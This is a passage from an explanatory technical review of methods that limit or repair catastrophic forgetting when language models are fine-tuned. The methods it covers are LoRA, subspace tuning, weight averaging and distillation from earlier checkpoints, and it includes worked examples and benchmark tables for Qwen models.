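The drop after full fine-tuning is far larger than the variation between repeated tests. But AIME is a mathematics test, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated skills. The LoRA model was also trained for half as many steps as the fully fine-tuned one. Verma suggests that full fine-tuning damaged the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which LoRA did not change. Copying the original versions of those layers into the fully fine-tuned model would quickly test this.

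The learning rate may help explain why the two studies disagree. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for LoRA, a hundred times the rate for full fine-tuning. They tried several rates for full fine-tuning but report only one for LoRA, so a lower LoRA rate might have caused less forgetting.

Results from supervised training also conflict. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small text-classification model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA also learned less, and its final average accuracy over all the tasks was lower (59.5% compared with 64.5%).

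In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), ordinary LoRA retained less than training one set of matrices in full. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text, was 5.82 on code after LoRA and 3.64 after the second method, though the model trained with the second method had also learned the new material less well.

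*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few parameters and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of 12 settings. This doesn't show that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

LoRA and Deletion Tuning both let a developer store the change separately and switch it off, so requests that don't involve mathematics can go to the original model, however much the tuned model has forgotten. Requests that need both mathematics and an older skill would still suffer from any forgetting.

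### Subspace tuning

Subspace tuning (SST) selects where in the weights to make changes. Chavan and colleagues developed it as an alternative to reverse-KL penalties, which they found didn't stop forgetting after SFT. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part maps one input direction to one output direction, with a certain strength. They assume that the strongest parts carry most of a model's existing abilities.

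SST protects the strongest 99% of the directions and filters each proposed change to the weights:

permitted change = (I − UUᵀ) × proposed change × (I − VVᵀ)

U and V contain the protected output and input directions, and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Suppose a matrix has two parts, with strengths 5 and 1:

| | From strong input | From weak input |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix, to strong output | 5 | 0 |
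| Original matrix, to weak output | 0 | 1 |
| Proposed change, to strong output | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Proposed change, to weak output | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Permitted change, to strong output | 0 | 0 |
| Permitted change, to weak output | 0 | 0.4 |

Only changes to how the matrix maps weak input directions to weak output directions are kept. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, protecting 99% of the directions on each side leaves 41 free, so training can adjust 41 × 41 = 1,681 independent quantities out of 16.8 million.

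The filter has to act on the final change to the weights, because many optimisers rescale the gradient before applying it, which can push the change back into protected directions. When Chavan and colleagues filtered only the gradient in a small Qwen model, 69% of the final change was still in those directions.

They tested SST mainly by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on worked solutions in a new subject. The table shows scores after SFT on science and on finance, with and without SST.

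| Test | Before (%) | Science, SFT (%) | Science, SFT + SST (%) | Finance, SFT (%) | Finance, SFT + SST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.1 | 35.4 | 61.1 | 10.1 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.0 | 48.7 | 72.3 | 15.5 | 74.1 |
| GSM8K | 94.8 | 81.0 | 94.4 | 43.9 | 94.8 |
| HumanEval | 91.5 | 36.0 | 91.5 | 15.9 | 93.9 |
| IFEval | 85.6 | 34.2 | 81.1 | 33.1 | 86.0 |

SST kept nearly all the old scores, and the model learned the new subjects at least as well. Its science score rose from 60.2% to 85.4% with SST and to 76.1% without it. Some of the loss that SST prevented was probably a failure to produce usable output, because 10.1% on GPQA-Diamond is well below chance. Chavan and colleagues observed that after ordinary SFT the model often no longer wrote runnable code or followed the requested format.

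The protection was weaker in small models. After the same science training, Qwen3-1.7B lost 8.0 points on average with SST, while the 14B model lost 0.9. The protection also depended on how often SST recalculated the protected directions. Recalculating them every ten steps helped the model learn finance, but its GPQA-Diamond score fell to 40.4%.

SST helped much less with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning. After science training, the model's average on five older tests fell from 68.5% to 62.8% with SST and 63.0% without it. The large benefit for Qwen3 may also depend on settings, since most of those runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, as did the 8B SFT runs that Joshi and colleagues improved by retuning.

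SST's results all come from SFT or self-distillation, so its effect during reinforcement learning on mathematics is unknown. It might help less there, because reinforcement learning already tends to avoid the strongest directions. The closest test is CARE-RL, by Zhang and colleagues, where protecting earlier directions brought only a modest gain.

Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest that avoiding the strongest directions isn't enough to limit forgetting. In each matrix, they marked the half of the weights that contribute most to its 128 strongest directions. If changes were random, 50% would fall on marked weights. The actual share was 41 to 46% for full fine-tuning with GRPO and 43 to 46% for Deletion Tuning. Both methods avoided the marked weights about equally, so this avoidance doesn't explain why Deletion Tuning forgot less.

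### Averaging with the original weights

The cheapest repair requires no training. A developer averages each weight in the trained model with its original value:

new weight = α × original weight + (1 − α) × trained weight

If training moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, an α of 0.25 gives 0.33. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) used this method on image models, and researchers later applied it to language models.

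Plotting old skills against new ones as α goes from 0 to 1 gives a trade-off curve. Suppose mathematics training raised a mathematics score from 60% to 80% and lowered a science score from 50% to 40%. If both scores changed in proportion to α, an α of 0.25 would give 75% in mathematics and 42.5% in science, which only trades one skill for the other. Averaging is more useful if the curve bows outward, for example through 79% in mathematics and 47% in science.

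*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared many ways of reducing the loss of abilities caused by reinforcement learning on human preferences, and found that averaging the model's weights from before and after this training was particularly effective. Using different averaging ratios α for different layers further improved the trade-off between reward and retained abilities. The models included OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B, which are small by current standards, and the training wasn't on mathematics.

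Averaging has been less encouraging for reasoning models. Harmon and colleagues took three 7B models, none trained with reinforcement learning, and averaged each one's weights with those of its earlier checkpoint. Mixing in even a small share of the earlier weights made two of the models worse, one of them severely. The third improved slightly overall but still got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training had moved the weights too far for averaging to work. Averaging might work better after reinforcement learning, which usually moves the weights less.

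Averaging might also do little more than undo some of the training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most weights move in nearly a straight line during RLVR. If every weight moved in a straight line at a constant speed, an α of 0.25 would recreate the checkpoint from three-quarters of the way through training. A fair test should therefore compare the averaged model with an earlier checkpoint that has the same mathematics score.

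*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged model weights after SFT on mathematics, then trained the resulting models with GRPO. The averaged models reached higher pass@1 with less data than models that hadn't been averaged, but these results measure mathematical learning, not retention.

Developers can also average the weights of models that specialise in different subjects. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models forgot less when they stayed closer to the original weights. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), merging recovered 99.0% of the specialists' gains with Qwen3-8B and 87.3% with Qwen3-1.7B. These percentages measure how well merging combines new skills, but a merged model could still have lost skills that none of the specialists practised.

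### Distillation from an earlier checkpoint

On-policy distillation uses an earlier version of the model as a teacher. The damaged model writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage of a token is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(damaged model's probability)

If the damaged model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the advantage is −0.69, and training makes the token less likely. If the damaged model gave it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own advantage.

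Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) tested whether distillation could repair forgetting. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model using general chat prompts.

| Version | Questions about the documents (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
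| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 version after distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed version had lost on IFEval and also improved its knowledge of the documents. The experiment started from this mildly damaged version, so it doesn't show whether distillation could have restored the one that scored 45%. The damage came from fine-tuning on documents, not from reinforcement learning on mathematics. LoRA didn't prevent it, and the LoRA model also learned less about the documents.

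Training on the original model's saved answers is a poorer repair than distillation. When Thinking Machines used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on answers the model had generated, its instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. Small random differences between batches changed the model, so the saved answers no longer matched what it would generate. In distillation, the model keeps generating new answers while the teacher stays fixed.

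Chavan and colleagues tried a repair called ReInvoke on more severe forgetting, in Qwen3-8B after ordinary SFT. ReInvoke also uses KL divergence to pull a damaged model back towards the original. "Old skills" here means the average score on the five tests in the SST table, which was 81.0% before training.

| SFT subject | Old skills after SFT (%) | Old skills after repair (%) | New subject after SFT (%) | New subject after repair (%) |
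|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 55.5 | 70.3 | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| Pathology | 34.7 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| Medicine | 36.3 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| Finance | 23.7 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 72.2 |

The repair recovered more than four-fifths of the loss in the pathology and medicine models, but none in the finance model. It also removed about half of what the science model had newly learned. The most striking recovery was on HumanEval, where the medicine model's score rose from 0.0% to 86.6%. The model is unlikely to have relearned programming from nothing, so most of that ability probably survived the SFT.

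Some developers now routinely use distillation after reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final distillation stage that recovers skills from earlier stages. The last checkpoint from each earlier stage is the teacher for prompts from that stage's training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, describes a similar stage midway through training. The developers had noticed that some kinds of RLVR shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its mathematics, so they used the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the mathematics teacher.

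In a comparison using only mathematics prompts, distillation raised the Nvidia model's AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. The gap is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence that distillation works better. The comparison also measured the recovery of mathematics, not of skills that mathematics training had weakened.

*Agentic-OPD* (2026) studies forgetting within a single training run. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO in five domains where the model uses outside tools, and kept every checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints then served as teachers for skills the model had gained and later lost, which recovered some of those skills but not all. The same kind of loss occurs in mathematics, where the paper cites forgetting scores of 6.4% to 56.1% for models trained with SFT or reinforcement learning.

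None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train a model only on mathematics and then distilled from its starting checkpoint to restore unrelated skills. Distilling from that checkpoint on mathematics prompts would undo the model's progress, because the checkpoint is worse at mathematics. A developer could instead use the starting checkpoint as the teacher for chat, coding and safety prompts, and the mathematics-trained model as the teacher for mathematics prompts.
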